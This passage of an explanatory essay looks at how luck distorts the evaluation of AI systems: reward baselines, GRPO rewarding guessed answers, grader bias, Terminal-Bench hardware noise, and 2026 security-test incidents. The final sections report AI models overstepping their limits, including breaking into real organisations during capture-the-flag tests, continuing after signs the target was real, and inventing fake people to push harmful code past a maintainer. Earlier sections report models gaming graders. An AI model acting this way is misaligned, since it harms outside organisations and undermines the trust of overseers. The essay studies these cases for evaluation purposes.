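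They illustrate the idea with Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and wins the game. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the expected result before the game was about 0, so the usual method would reinforce everything Alice did, including her mistakes. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill would be close to 1, so Alice's mistakes would earn almost no credit.

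Such a baseline must not contain any information about the action. In the worked example, suppose the developer uses a baseline of 1 plus the shock after A and 0 plus the shock after B. The baseline always equals the reward, so every update is zero and the system never learns to prefer A. The proof fails because b now depends on the action and cannot be moved outside the sum. Mesnard and colleagues compare the result to learned helplessness, because the system treats every outcome as chance. A head office makes a similar mistake when it ignores the whole loss from a port strike.

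A developer can sometimes meet this condition by hand. When training a system to play a computer game, for example, the developer can include the opponent's hidden position in the baseline, because the system's current move did not cause it. Mesnard and colleagues designed a method to find such information automatically. One neural network summarizes the record of the whole attempt in a way that helps predict the reward. A second network is trained to predict the action from the summary, and the training program penalizes the first network if the summary improves those predictions.

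They tested this on a simple task in which the system had to match a number and random noise was added to its reward. As the noise grew, ordinary policy-gradient training became much worse, while the hindsight method was barely affected. With very little noise, however, the hindsight method did worse than ordinary training. Its summary still contained some information about the action, so it treated some of the reward that the system had earned as luck.

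In a harder test, the system could pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next and use the key to open a door in the last. Opening the door was worth 1. In one version, each apple was worth either 1 or 10, chosen at random for each attempt, so luck with the apples affected the total reward far more than opening the door did. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the hindsight method learned much faster. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved the task.

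### Splitting a result into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, go further and divide the whole return, meaning the total reward from an attempt, into three parts:

return = average return + skill + luck

The average return is what the system can expect from its starting point. Skill is the sum of how much better each of the system's actions was than its average action in that situation. Pan and Schölkopf treat nature as a second player that chooses what happens after each action. Luck is the sum of how much better each of nature's choices was than the average of what could have followed. If the developer discounts future rewards, later steps count for less in both sums.

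In the worked example, a reward of 11 consists of an average of 0.5, skill of 0.5 and luck of 10. In a free lottery where one ticket in a million wins $1 million, every player has an average return of $1 and no skill. The winner's luck is $999,999 and everyone else's is −$1.

The split gives a risky decision the same credit however it turns out. In Baron and Hershey's heart operation case, the physician would be credited with the decision's average value, and whether the patient lived would count as luck.

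Skill in this sense compares each action with the system's own usual behaviour, so it is not a general measure of how good the system is. A system that makes the best move every time would have a skill of zero. An evaluator comparing systems would need a common standard.

Pan and Schölkopf tested separating skill from luck on five simplified Atari games. In the games without randomness, a method that estimated both did about as well as one that estimated only skill. Estimating both worked best in the games with randomness, followed by estimating only skill and then neither. The method requires the probability of each outcome, which it had to learn with an additional neural network, and this takes more computing.

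### Replaying an attempt with different actions

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the credit for a single attempt among its actions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing what a group earns together. The method treats each action as a member of the group and credits it with the average amount it adds, taken over every order in which the members could have joined.

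To estimate these amounts, the program replays the attempt, replacing some of the actions with new ones drawn from the system's usual behaviour. Wherever the replay has the same situation and action as the original, it reuses the same random events. The program then subtracts the replayed result from the original, which cancels out luck that affected both.

In a test called SkillLuck, the system takes 100 actions, the first of which chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, while on the luck branch a coin flip does. The best policy is therefore to take the skill branch and choose the correct last action, but the reward arrives almost 100 steps after the choice of branch.

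Without added noise, several rival methods did as well as the Shapley method or better. Li and colleagues attribute this to replaying each attempt only once, which gives a rough estimate. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, the Shapley method beat all its rivals, and two standard methods failed to learn the task. The replay doubles the number of steps per attempt, but the method needed at most a quarter as many attempts.

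Both this method and that of Mesnard and colleagues performed worse where there was little luck to remove. Any estimate of luck contains errors, so using one when there is no luck only adds error.

The evidence for the Shapley method comes from small artificial tasks that its inventors chose. The method also needs an environment in which the program can replay an attempt with different actions, which is easy in a game but much harder when a system deals with real customers. In a second test, which required up to 25 correct actions in a row, the program replayed each attempt 16 times. The method learned from fewer attempts than competing methods but did not use fewer simulation steps overall.

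### Group averages in the training of language models

Developers now train many language models on questions with answers that a program can check. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, give the quantity that replaces R − b in the update:

(score of this answer − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

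A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. Training then subtracts the average score of the group of answers to the same question and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight answers to an easy question are right, each right answer counts for 0.38 and the wrong one for −2.65. If only one of eight answers to a hard question is right, it counts for 2.65 and each wrong one for −0.38. The model did not choose the question, so the question's difficulty is observable luck. Subtracting the group average removes this luck, as relative performance evaluation does.

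The group average slightly breaks the rule for baselines because it includes the answer's own score. In a group of eight, this shrinks the average update by an eighth but does not change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts.

Subtracting the group average does not remove the luck of a single answer. Suppose a question has four options and the model guesses the right one. The other answers in the group did not share that luck, so comparing the guess with them cannot reveal it. If the program checks only the final answer, it gives the guess the same credit as an answer the model worked out. In the terms used for executives, the luck is then unobservable noise.

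Training does not always encourage guessing, because wrong guesses lose credit. Suppose that the model works out four answers correctly and guesses four more, of which one is right. Each right answer then counts for 0.77 and each wrong one for −1.29, so the average guess counts for −0.77. But if working the problem out succeeds one time in ten and guessing succeeds one time in four, training encourages guessing. Guessing is therefore most likely to persist on questions that the model cannot yet solve.

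*Gazal-R1* (2025) reports this problem in a medical model trained this way on multiple-choice questions. The answers could often be guessed, and the model could reach the right letter through illogical or factually incorrect reasoning.

### How often right answers rest on faulty reasoning

Researchers call a right answer with faulty reasoning a false positive. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found them across a range of openly available models, question sets and ways of generating answers. How common they are depends on the model, the difficulty of the questions and how strictly researchers define a fault.

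When Ding and colleagues used an AI model to check the reasoning of three other models, it found faults in the reasoning behind 20% to 40% of their right answers. They then trained a model with GRPO, rewarding it for results. The model answered more questions correctly as training went on, but the share of its right answers with faulty reasoning stayed at about 30%.

Small models seem to do worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyzed 10,734 answers from three small models and found faulty reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. It counted reasoning as faulty if it scored below 0.8 on a measure of reasoning quality, so a lower cutoff would reduce these figures.

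Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* that more capable models also reach right answers by shortcuts, such as guessing a formula, trying numbers until one fits, and generalising from a few cases. Shortcuts accounted for 2.2% of right answers on common mathematical problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Across leading models, the share ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%. Removing these answers can change which model looks better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 48.1% to 46.9%, but without the shortcuts it trailed by 38.0% to 41.7%.

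Ren and colleagues checked their AI judges on 300 solutions labelled by experts with doctorates. The judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts identified, so the researchers describe their shortcut rates as lower bounds. But their figures imply that the experts found no shortcuts in about a third of the solutions that the judges flagged. These errors nearly cancelled in this sample, where the judges flagged 32.4% of solutions and the experts 35.2%, but they may not cancel elsewhere.

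A shortcut is not always luck. One problem asked for six consecutive prime numbers with a given product. The model took the sixth root of the product and tested nearby numbers. This bypasses the number theory the question was meant to test, but it would work again on a similar question. Guessing a formula is closer to luck, and accounted for 66% of the shortcuts in physics.

Other right answers may come from memory. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions with "miracle steps", where the right result appears without any valid derivation. They had the model answer the same questions without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the questions with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives. In the American Invitational Mathematics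 Examination (AIME), one of the competitions they used, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably seen some of the answers in its training data, but they have not shown that this is the cause.

Newer models made fewer of these errors but still made some. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5 used faulty reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini did so in 12 of 25. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that invite such errors.

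A right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of AI models to look for faults in solutions to the 2026 AIME. Solutions with right answers averaged 0.17 fatal errors, compared with 2.31 for those with wrong answers. A developer who rewards right answers therefore tends to reward sound reasoning, but also rewards luck.

### What grading the reasoning changes

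A grader who reads the reasoning can sometimes tell whether an answer was guessed or derived, which makes part of the luck observable. Ding and colleagues use this to correct the reward. A right answer with sound reasoning still scores 1 and a wrong answer still scores −1, but a right answer with faulty reasoning scores 0.

As the model improves, the group average rises, and training starts to make these answers less likely once sound answers outnumber wrong ones. Suppose that early in training a group of eight contains one sound answer, two right answers with faulty reasoning and five wrong ones. The average score is −0.5, so the faulty but right answers are above average and become more likely. Later, with five sound answers, two faulty ones and one wrong one, the average is 0.5, so the faulty ones are below average and become less likely.

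The models Ding and colleagues trained this way gave more right answers on mathematics and science tests, and fewer of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. The grading added less than 20% to training time. When they instead scored right answers with faulty reasoning as badly as wrong answers from the start, the model still ended up better than with ordinary rewards, but it improved more slowly at first. Rewarding lucky or careless successes seems to help a model that cannot yet do better.

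Mang and colleagues had an AI model write a marking scheme for each problem, then trained a smaller model to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. They used this score, instead of whether the answer was correct, as the reward for training a model to solve problems. After training, they let that model try each problem from the 2024 AIME up to 1,024 times. The share of problems with at least one solution that had a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell by 71%. However, harmless slips became more common, perhaps because the solutions were longer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes and checked the final solutions. This could favour the new method, but a comparison with human markers found no such preference.

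Models can also learn to exploit a grader. Ding and colleagues tried rewarding a model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write down only the steps it was most likely to get right. Its score rose early in training and then stalled, and its reasoning had more gaps.

Ren and colleagues instead told models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. On a set of hard mathematical problems, the share of right answers fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and models declined 27.3% of the questions. The instruction removed most of the shortcuts, but the share of questions answered correctly without a shortcut also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

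AI graders have a bias too, and can overlook flawed reasoning when the final answer is correct. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models as graders on correct solutions to mathematical problems whose reasoning had been damaged without changing the answer, for example by deleting an essential step or shuffling the order. The models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, but the best grader, Claude Fable 5, noticed 83.4% of the damaged solutions, and GPT-5 noticed 51.6%.

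GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that justified its answer with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and credited it with an equation it did not contain. Models trained to check reasoning step by step also did badly. In four openly available models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal signals produced by the right answer with those produced by a wrong one, and the verdict often changed. This is close to outcome bias, since a right answer led the graders to rate the reasoning higher than it deserved.

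People were less affected, although they worked only on the easier problems. The 195 American adults in the same study solved 80.8% of the problems they were given and noticed 74.5% of the damaged solutions. Like the AI models, they did badly when a step was missing.

Hiding the official answer from the grader is not enough to prevent this bias. Ren and colleagues hid it from their judges, but a capable AI model can solve the problem itself and compare answers. Sun and colleagues found that their graders often did this, and then overlooked faults in solutions that reached the same answer.

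## Terminal-Bench: AI test scores that moved with the hardware

Luck affects AI systems' test scores as well as their rewards in training. Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents from Stanford University and the Laude Institute, is well suited to measuring this luck because an evaluator can rerun the same system under different conditions, which is impossible with an oil executive. The test measures ability rather than alignment, but its users also have to separate what a system did from the conditions it worked under.

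Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in software engineering, data science, security and other fields. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of written instructions, a container (a closed-off part of a computer with its own software), automatic checks and a reference solution. The agent works by typing commands in the container and succeeds if its work passes the checks. One example from Vals AI, a company that runs the test independently, is training a model with fastText, a program for classifying text.

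The people who write a task set how many processors, how much memory and how much time the agent gets. The agent has no say in these limits or in how strictly the evaluator's computers enforce them, but the evaluator can look up both, so they are observable luck, like the price of crude for an oil company's board.

### Six resource settings

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, noticed the problem. Its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

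The cause was how its computers enforced the memory limit. An evaluator can set both the amount of memory a container is guaranteed and the amount at which the computer shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the amount the task specified, so a container that briefly exceeded it crashed. The leaderboard's computers tolerated brief excesses, which are common because an agent needs far more memory when it installs software or runs tests than when it waits for the model's next command. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of how agents use computing resources, recorded changes in memory use of up to 2.9 GB within one second.

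Anthropic then ran the test under six settings, from strict enforcement of the specified resources to no limit. The model, the tasks and the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) stayed the same. The table shows three of the settings.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Specified amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
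| Up to three times the specified amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (not significant) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (significant) |

Allowing three times the specified resources removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors but hardly changed the score. Most of the agents whose containers crashed were not on track to solve the task, so they still failed with more memory.

Other Claude models also did better with more resources, by varying amounts, though Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. At Amazon's cloud computing division, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models with and without the limits on memory and time for *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. Removing both limits raised success rates by roughly 5% to 10%. Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose programming tasks need less memory. Five times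 the memory raised scores there by 1.54 points.

### What to do with crashed runs

An evaluator who ignored crashed runs to filter out this luck would overcorrect, because Anthropic found that most of those runs would have failed anyway. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs and 6 crash. Leaving out the crashed runs raises its score from 60% to 60 out of 94, or 64%. This is accurate only if the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the others. Otherwise, the agent gets credit for successes it was unlikely to have.

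Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the agent, whatever the cause, because dropping runs can inflate scores. But *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, excluded runs that ended for technical reasons from its analysis of why agents failed. These made up about 27% of all runs, so the choice can matter a great deal.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a newer test in which agents make programs run faster, uses a rule between the two. It excludes runs interrupted by failures outside the agent's control, but counts those in which the agent used up the memory. This rule resembles the accountants' controllability principle and has the same weakness. When an agent briefly exceeds a tight memory limit, the excess depends on both the agent's memory use and the limit the evaluator chose. The same memory use would have done no harm on the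 leaderboard's computers.

### When extra memory changes the method

Between three times the specified resources and no limit, errors fell by 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The agents were now solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running tests that needed a lot of memory.

In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several quantities depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis. This works with plenty of memory, but under tight limits the container crashes during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only what Python already includes, which takes far less memory.

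The simple theory of pay assumes that luck adds the same amount to a result whatever the agent does, but that assumption fails here. Suppose two agents take the same test under both tight and generous hardware limits.

| Agent | Score with tight limits | Score with generous limits |
|---|---|---|
| Installs large packages | 54% | 66% |
| Writes lean code | 60% | 60% |

Generous limits add 6 points on average. An evaluator who has only the generous scores and subtracts 6 from each will estimate 60% for the first agent and 54% for the second, but their actual scores under tight limits are the reverse. To get it right, she would need to know how much each agent gains from extra memory, which she can learn only by running both under both limits. She would then have two rankings, and the one from the tight limits is more useful to someone who will run the agent on a small computer.

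It may be reasonable to expect an agent to adapt to its computer, as a board may expect an oil executive to respond to the price of crude, but only if the agent knows the computer's limits. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage changing workloads, the instructions state that the container has four processors and 8 GB of memory, and the paper warns that anyone who changes these limits must also change the instructions. But the test did not enforce the memory limit, so an agent that stayed below 8 GB to avoid a crash was guarding against something that might never have happened.

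### Time limits and slow harnesses

For some systems, time limits affect scores even more than memory does. On a repaired version of Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed runs timed out. The share ranged from 18% for agents using Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% for those using Anthropic's Claude Code.

They then allowed up to 32 times as much time as usual. Under the normal limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, the company's own harness, than with Terminus-2, the test's standard harness. The extra time closed that gap and shrank a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points. Most of the apparent difference in ability between the harnesses was therefore a difference in speed.

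An agent's speed depends partly on what it does and partly on luck. Anthropic's staff have noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the servers that run the models respond more slowly when busy, but the company has not measured the variation.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have rejected scores earned under easier limits. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (Terminal-Bench, 2025) reports that the company OpenBlock Labs submitted a score that would have put its agent first, but had given the agent 30 minutes for every task. The rules allowed less time than that for 75 of the 80 tasks in the first version of the test, and more for three. The maintainers removed the score and asked for a new one, without trying to estimate how much the extra time had helped. The company ran the test again with the correct limits, and its agent still came first.

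### The audit of version 2.0

Faulty tasks are another source of luck in these scores, besides hardware. Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0, its makers had people and AI models review the tasks and look for ways to cheat. Within months of the release, users had filed more than 50 defect reports. Buchanan and colleagues audited the tasks and found that 28 of the 89 needed repair, including 14 that earlier audits and reports had missed.

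In 16 tasks, the instructions and the automatic checks did not match, so the checks could reject a valid solution. Twelve tasks had changed since release because they relied on outside software or websites, and eight had limits or other settings that could make a correct solution fail. Some tasks had more than one of these defects.

AI models did much of the searching, and humans had to approve the repairs. The audit's reported figures imply that the models flagged about 35 tasks, including about 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired. An evaluator can observe this kind of luck only by looking for it, and she may still miss some.

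After the repairs, the average success rate across all tested agents rose from 5% to 80% on a task that asks for a single file that works in two programming languages. The checks had been rejecting valid solutions. Other agents had benefited from a fault in the container for a task about fixing a document's layout. The fault had left the checks with nothing to compare the result against, so they passed work that the repaired version rejects. The success rate on that task fell from 53% to 37%.

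Terminal-Bench (2026) released the repaired tasks as version 2.1 in May. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code had the largest gain, 12.1 points.

### Why the ranking hardly changed

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, counting each pairing of a model with a harness as a separate agent. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The standard formula is

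rank correlation = 1 − 6·D/(n³ − n)

where n is the number of agents and D is the sum of the squared changes in their positions. With 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 implies that D is about 48, so a typical agent moved by about one and a half places. None moved by more than three.

The agents kept their order because they had all faced the same broken tasks. Comparing agents cancels much of this shared luck, which is the idea behind relative performance evaluation. The scores themselves were less stable, so anyone who compared an old agent's score on version 2.0 with a new agent's score on version 2.1 would credit the new agent for the repairs. A developer who planned to take extra precautions once a model scored above, say, 70% would make the same mistake.

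The luck did not affect all agents equally, though. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs helped agents that could solve hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the general trend predicted and rose three places, while the two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. A high rank correlation is also easier to get when some agents are far better than others and 61 of the 89 tasks stay the same, so it is weak evidence about the order of two agents that are a point apart.

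Comparison also removes only the luck that agents share. All 19 faced the same defects, but developers who test their own models use their own computers. If one developer allows unlimited memory and another strictly enforces the limits, comparing their models' scores doesn't remove the effect of the hardware.

### What the maintainers changed

In version 2.1, the maintainers raised resource limits only on tasks that the limits had made unreliable, aiming to provide at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the checks needed. This ensures that at least one correct solution can finish, but an agent that uses a more demanding method may still run out of memory or time.

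Version 3.0, which came out in July 2026 with 74 harder tasks, tells agents how long they have. Version 4.0 followed soon afterwards. According to Terminal-Bench, its maintainers adopted Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then choosing a setting that does not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the calibration experiments.

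This avoids the problem of subtraction, because limits that rarely stop an agent leave little luck to subtract. However, the test no longer rewards agents for using fewer resources. The maintainers also publish costs and counts of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, so users can still consider efficiency. On the new version, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit, but the maintainers had not turned on a longer-output option that might have helped.

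They also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that the newest models always solved. Under their new numbering rules, a change to the agents' resources or instructions requires every agent to retake the test, while a change to the checks only requires regrading old work. This stops people from comparing scores earned under different conditions.

### Whether developers report their settings

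Some developers now publish their test conditions. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as 65.4%. It also lists the type of computer, the guaranteed resources, a ceiling of three times that amount and the standard time limits. Anthropic ran each task 15 times, in three batches at different times. It tested competitors on the same computers and reported that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with the standard harness and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Claude's lead was therefore about 8 points or less than 1, depending on which harness GPT-5.2-Codex used.

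Gupta and colleagues found that developers generally publish scores from runs within the limits on memory and time, but that the published scores for the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models come from runs without those limits. Someone who compares a published Qwen score with a competitor's may therefore be crediting Qwen with several points that came from the lack of limits.

Even if hardware were fully reported, test setups would still differ in other ways. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, argues that the computing environment usually matters less than the harness, unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat. On SWE-bench Verified, it found that changing the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. But a gain from a better harness partly reflects the developer's skill in choosing it, unlike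 a gain from a higher memory limit.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of differences under 3 points unless the developers have documented and matched their settings. According to Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.5 scored 79.3% on version 2.1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% and GPT-5.6 Terra 78.4%. On version 3.0, they scored 17.8%, 21.1% and 20.8% respectively, which puts Grok last of the three instead of first.

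## The AI security tests of 2026: blaming the set-up or the model

A wrong memory limit can lower an AI agent's score on a programming test by a few points. In 2026, wrong network settings in security tests led AI systems to break into real organisations' computers. The systems' developers, the firm that built the tests and outside critics have since disagreed about whether to blame the set-up or the models.

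Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can attack computers to decide what precautions to take. In a common exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine belonging to a made-up company and find information hidden there. The developer turns off the filters that normally block such work, because they would hide what the model can do. The test is safe only if its network has no connection to the outside world.

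### How the models reached real organisations

On July 21, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had got out of a sealed environment through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then checked its own records, reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents in six runs, involving three models and three organisations.

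These models had no barrier to break through. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the Israeli firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden information. When they could not reach or defeat their intended targets, they found and attacked real systems. The table summarises Anthropic's July account.

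| Model | Runs | What it did | What it did after signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed | Concluded that everything was simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Stopped |

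Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was the actual year.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious.

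Other developers had similar problems with Irregular's tests. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had reached the internet through a configuration error and hacked another company. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Henrys notes in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities* that OpenAI also reported that an error by Irregular had connected its agents to the internet.

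### Who blamed what

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had used an open connection and arguably had good reason to think that everything was simulated, and the most recent model had stopped by itself. This explanation suited Anthropic, which sells the models, because a test is easier to fix than a model. It also put the blame on Anthropic's own operations, and the company said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

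A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the set-up and the models, which it admitted were "not perfectly aligned". It said the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew its July interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was what they had written.

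A company's admission that its product is at fault deserves more weight than its denial. But Anthropic also stood to gain from the later account, which reports that its newest models behave better and supports its case for slowing AI development across the industry. It has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to the records for a separate investigation.

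Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, still blamed the set-up in November. According to Bloomberg, he said that the firm had not set up the isolation controls as intended, that the models had not subverted any safeguards, and that the firm had fixed the problem the same day. He was admitting his own company's mistake, but a simple mistake is less damaging to a testing firm than a problem it cannot fix. Irregular also works closely with the developers whose models would otherwise take the blame.

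Lahav's account explains how the models got onto the internet, but not why they did what they did there. Some critics also attribute the incidents to poor security at the companies involved. Others blame the models, or the companies' poor understanding of them. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI and draws attention to them, said after a later case that Anthropic did not have "as good a handle on their models as they think".

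### Separating the set-up from the conduct

The open connection was observable luck, because the models did not cause it and Anthropic could confirm it afterwards. The same is true of the false statement about internet access and the fictional company's unfortunate name. An evaluator who filters out this luck should not think worse of a model merely because its attack reached a real company. Anthropic had told the model to attack something, and a model with the same aims would have harmed nobody on a sealed network.

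The useful evidence is what a model did once it had signs that its target was real. A model does not cause an open connection, just as a manager does not cause a port strike, but either can respond well or badly. Unlike a company's board, Anthropic could also replay a run from a chosen point, change what the model saw and observe what it did next.

Opus 4.7 changed its behavior when told that it lacked permission, but evidence that the company was real had little effect. In replays from its run, the model acted against the company's website about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years lowered this only to 67%. A notice on the site that outsiders had no permission to enter lowered it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. An explicit ban in the instructions lowered it to zero. The model raised the question of permission unprompted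 in only 1.5% of replays.

Mythos 5 had more evidence that it was acting on real systems than it used. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from its run, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment about only 1%. When Anthropic added stronger evidence just before the model committed to publishing the software, the share of replays in which it mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route in every replay, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of replays.

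The internal research model looked best in July, because it recognised a real company and stopped. Anthropic cited this as one of several reasons for "cautious optimism" and said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it warned that three isolated incidents could not establish this. When Anthropic later replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the result for which Anthropic had given it credit may have been luck.

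The stop was not entirely luck, because the evidence did affect the model. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one, it never stopped. It might also have stopped later in many of the replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 300 actions 82% of the time. But if a model that carries on once is likely to keep carrying on, the true chances would be much lower. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

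The set-up also affected how the models behaved, so an evaluator cannot simply separate its effect from the model's. The research model started looking elsewhere after the test shut down its assigned target. In replays where the instructions offered a way to give up without a penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. This is partly why Anthropic is less concerned about that incident, although the model then attacked an organisation without asking whether it had permission.

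### Comparing models under the same conditions

The three models in the July report faced different tests, so comparing them does not remove the effect of luck. The research model's target disappeared, while Opus 4.7 found a real company with the right name. Anthropic made a fairer comparison by placing several models at the same point in the same run, just before the original model did harm. The table shows roughly how often each model chose not to go ahead on its next turn.

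| Run replayed | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7's | 17% | 48% | 82% |
| Mythos 5's | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model's | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |

The newer models generally did better, but Opus 5 did no better than the research model on the research model's run. On that run the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, which counts against the idea that more advanced models always behave more responsibly. The comparison also favours the models swapped in for the replay, because they continued from a point that the original model had reached through its own reasoning.

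Anthropic avoided this problem by also running its models from the beginning in a simulated test that they could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The exact rates are uncertain because the program running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

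Opus 4.7, which accounted for four of the seven incident runs, took a severely harmful action in 22% of these simulated runs. Opus 4.8 did so in 39%, although Anthropic found no incident for it. A model's record of real incidents may therefore depend partly on which faulty tests it happened to be given.

If the model's conduct was at fault, the blame falls on the developer that trained it. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task. It released the other because its staff found it much more usable and there was some weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

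Condemning that decision only because of what Mythos 5 did later would be outcome bias. The decision should be judged on what Anthropic knew at the time. Its tests showed the released version behaving slightly worse, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic had no test that combined an impossible task with mixed signs of whether the target was real, and a better question about its judgement is whether it should have had one.

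### When nobody is harmed

Good luck can mislead an evaluator as much as bad luck. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 tests in which agents tried to solve a security challenge. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

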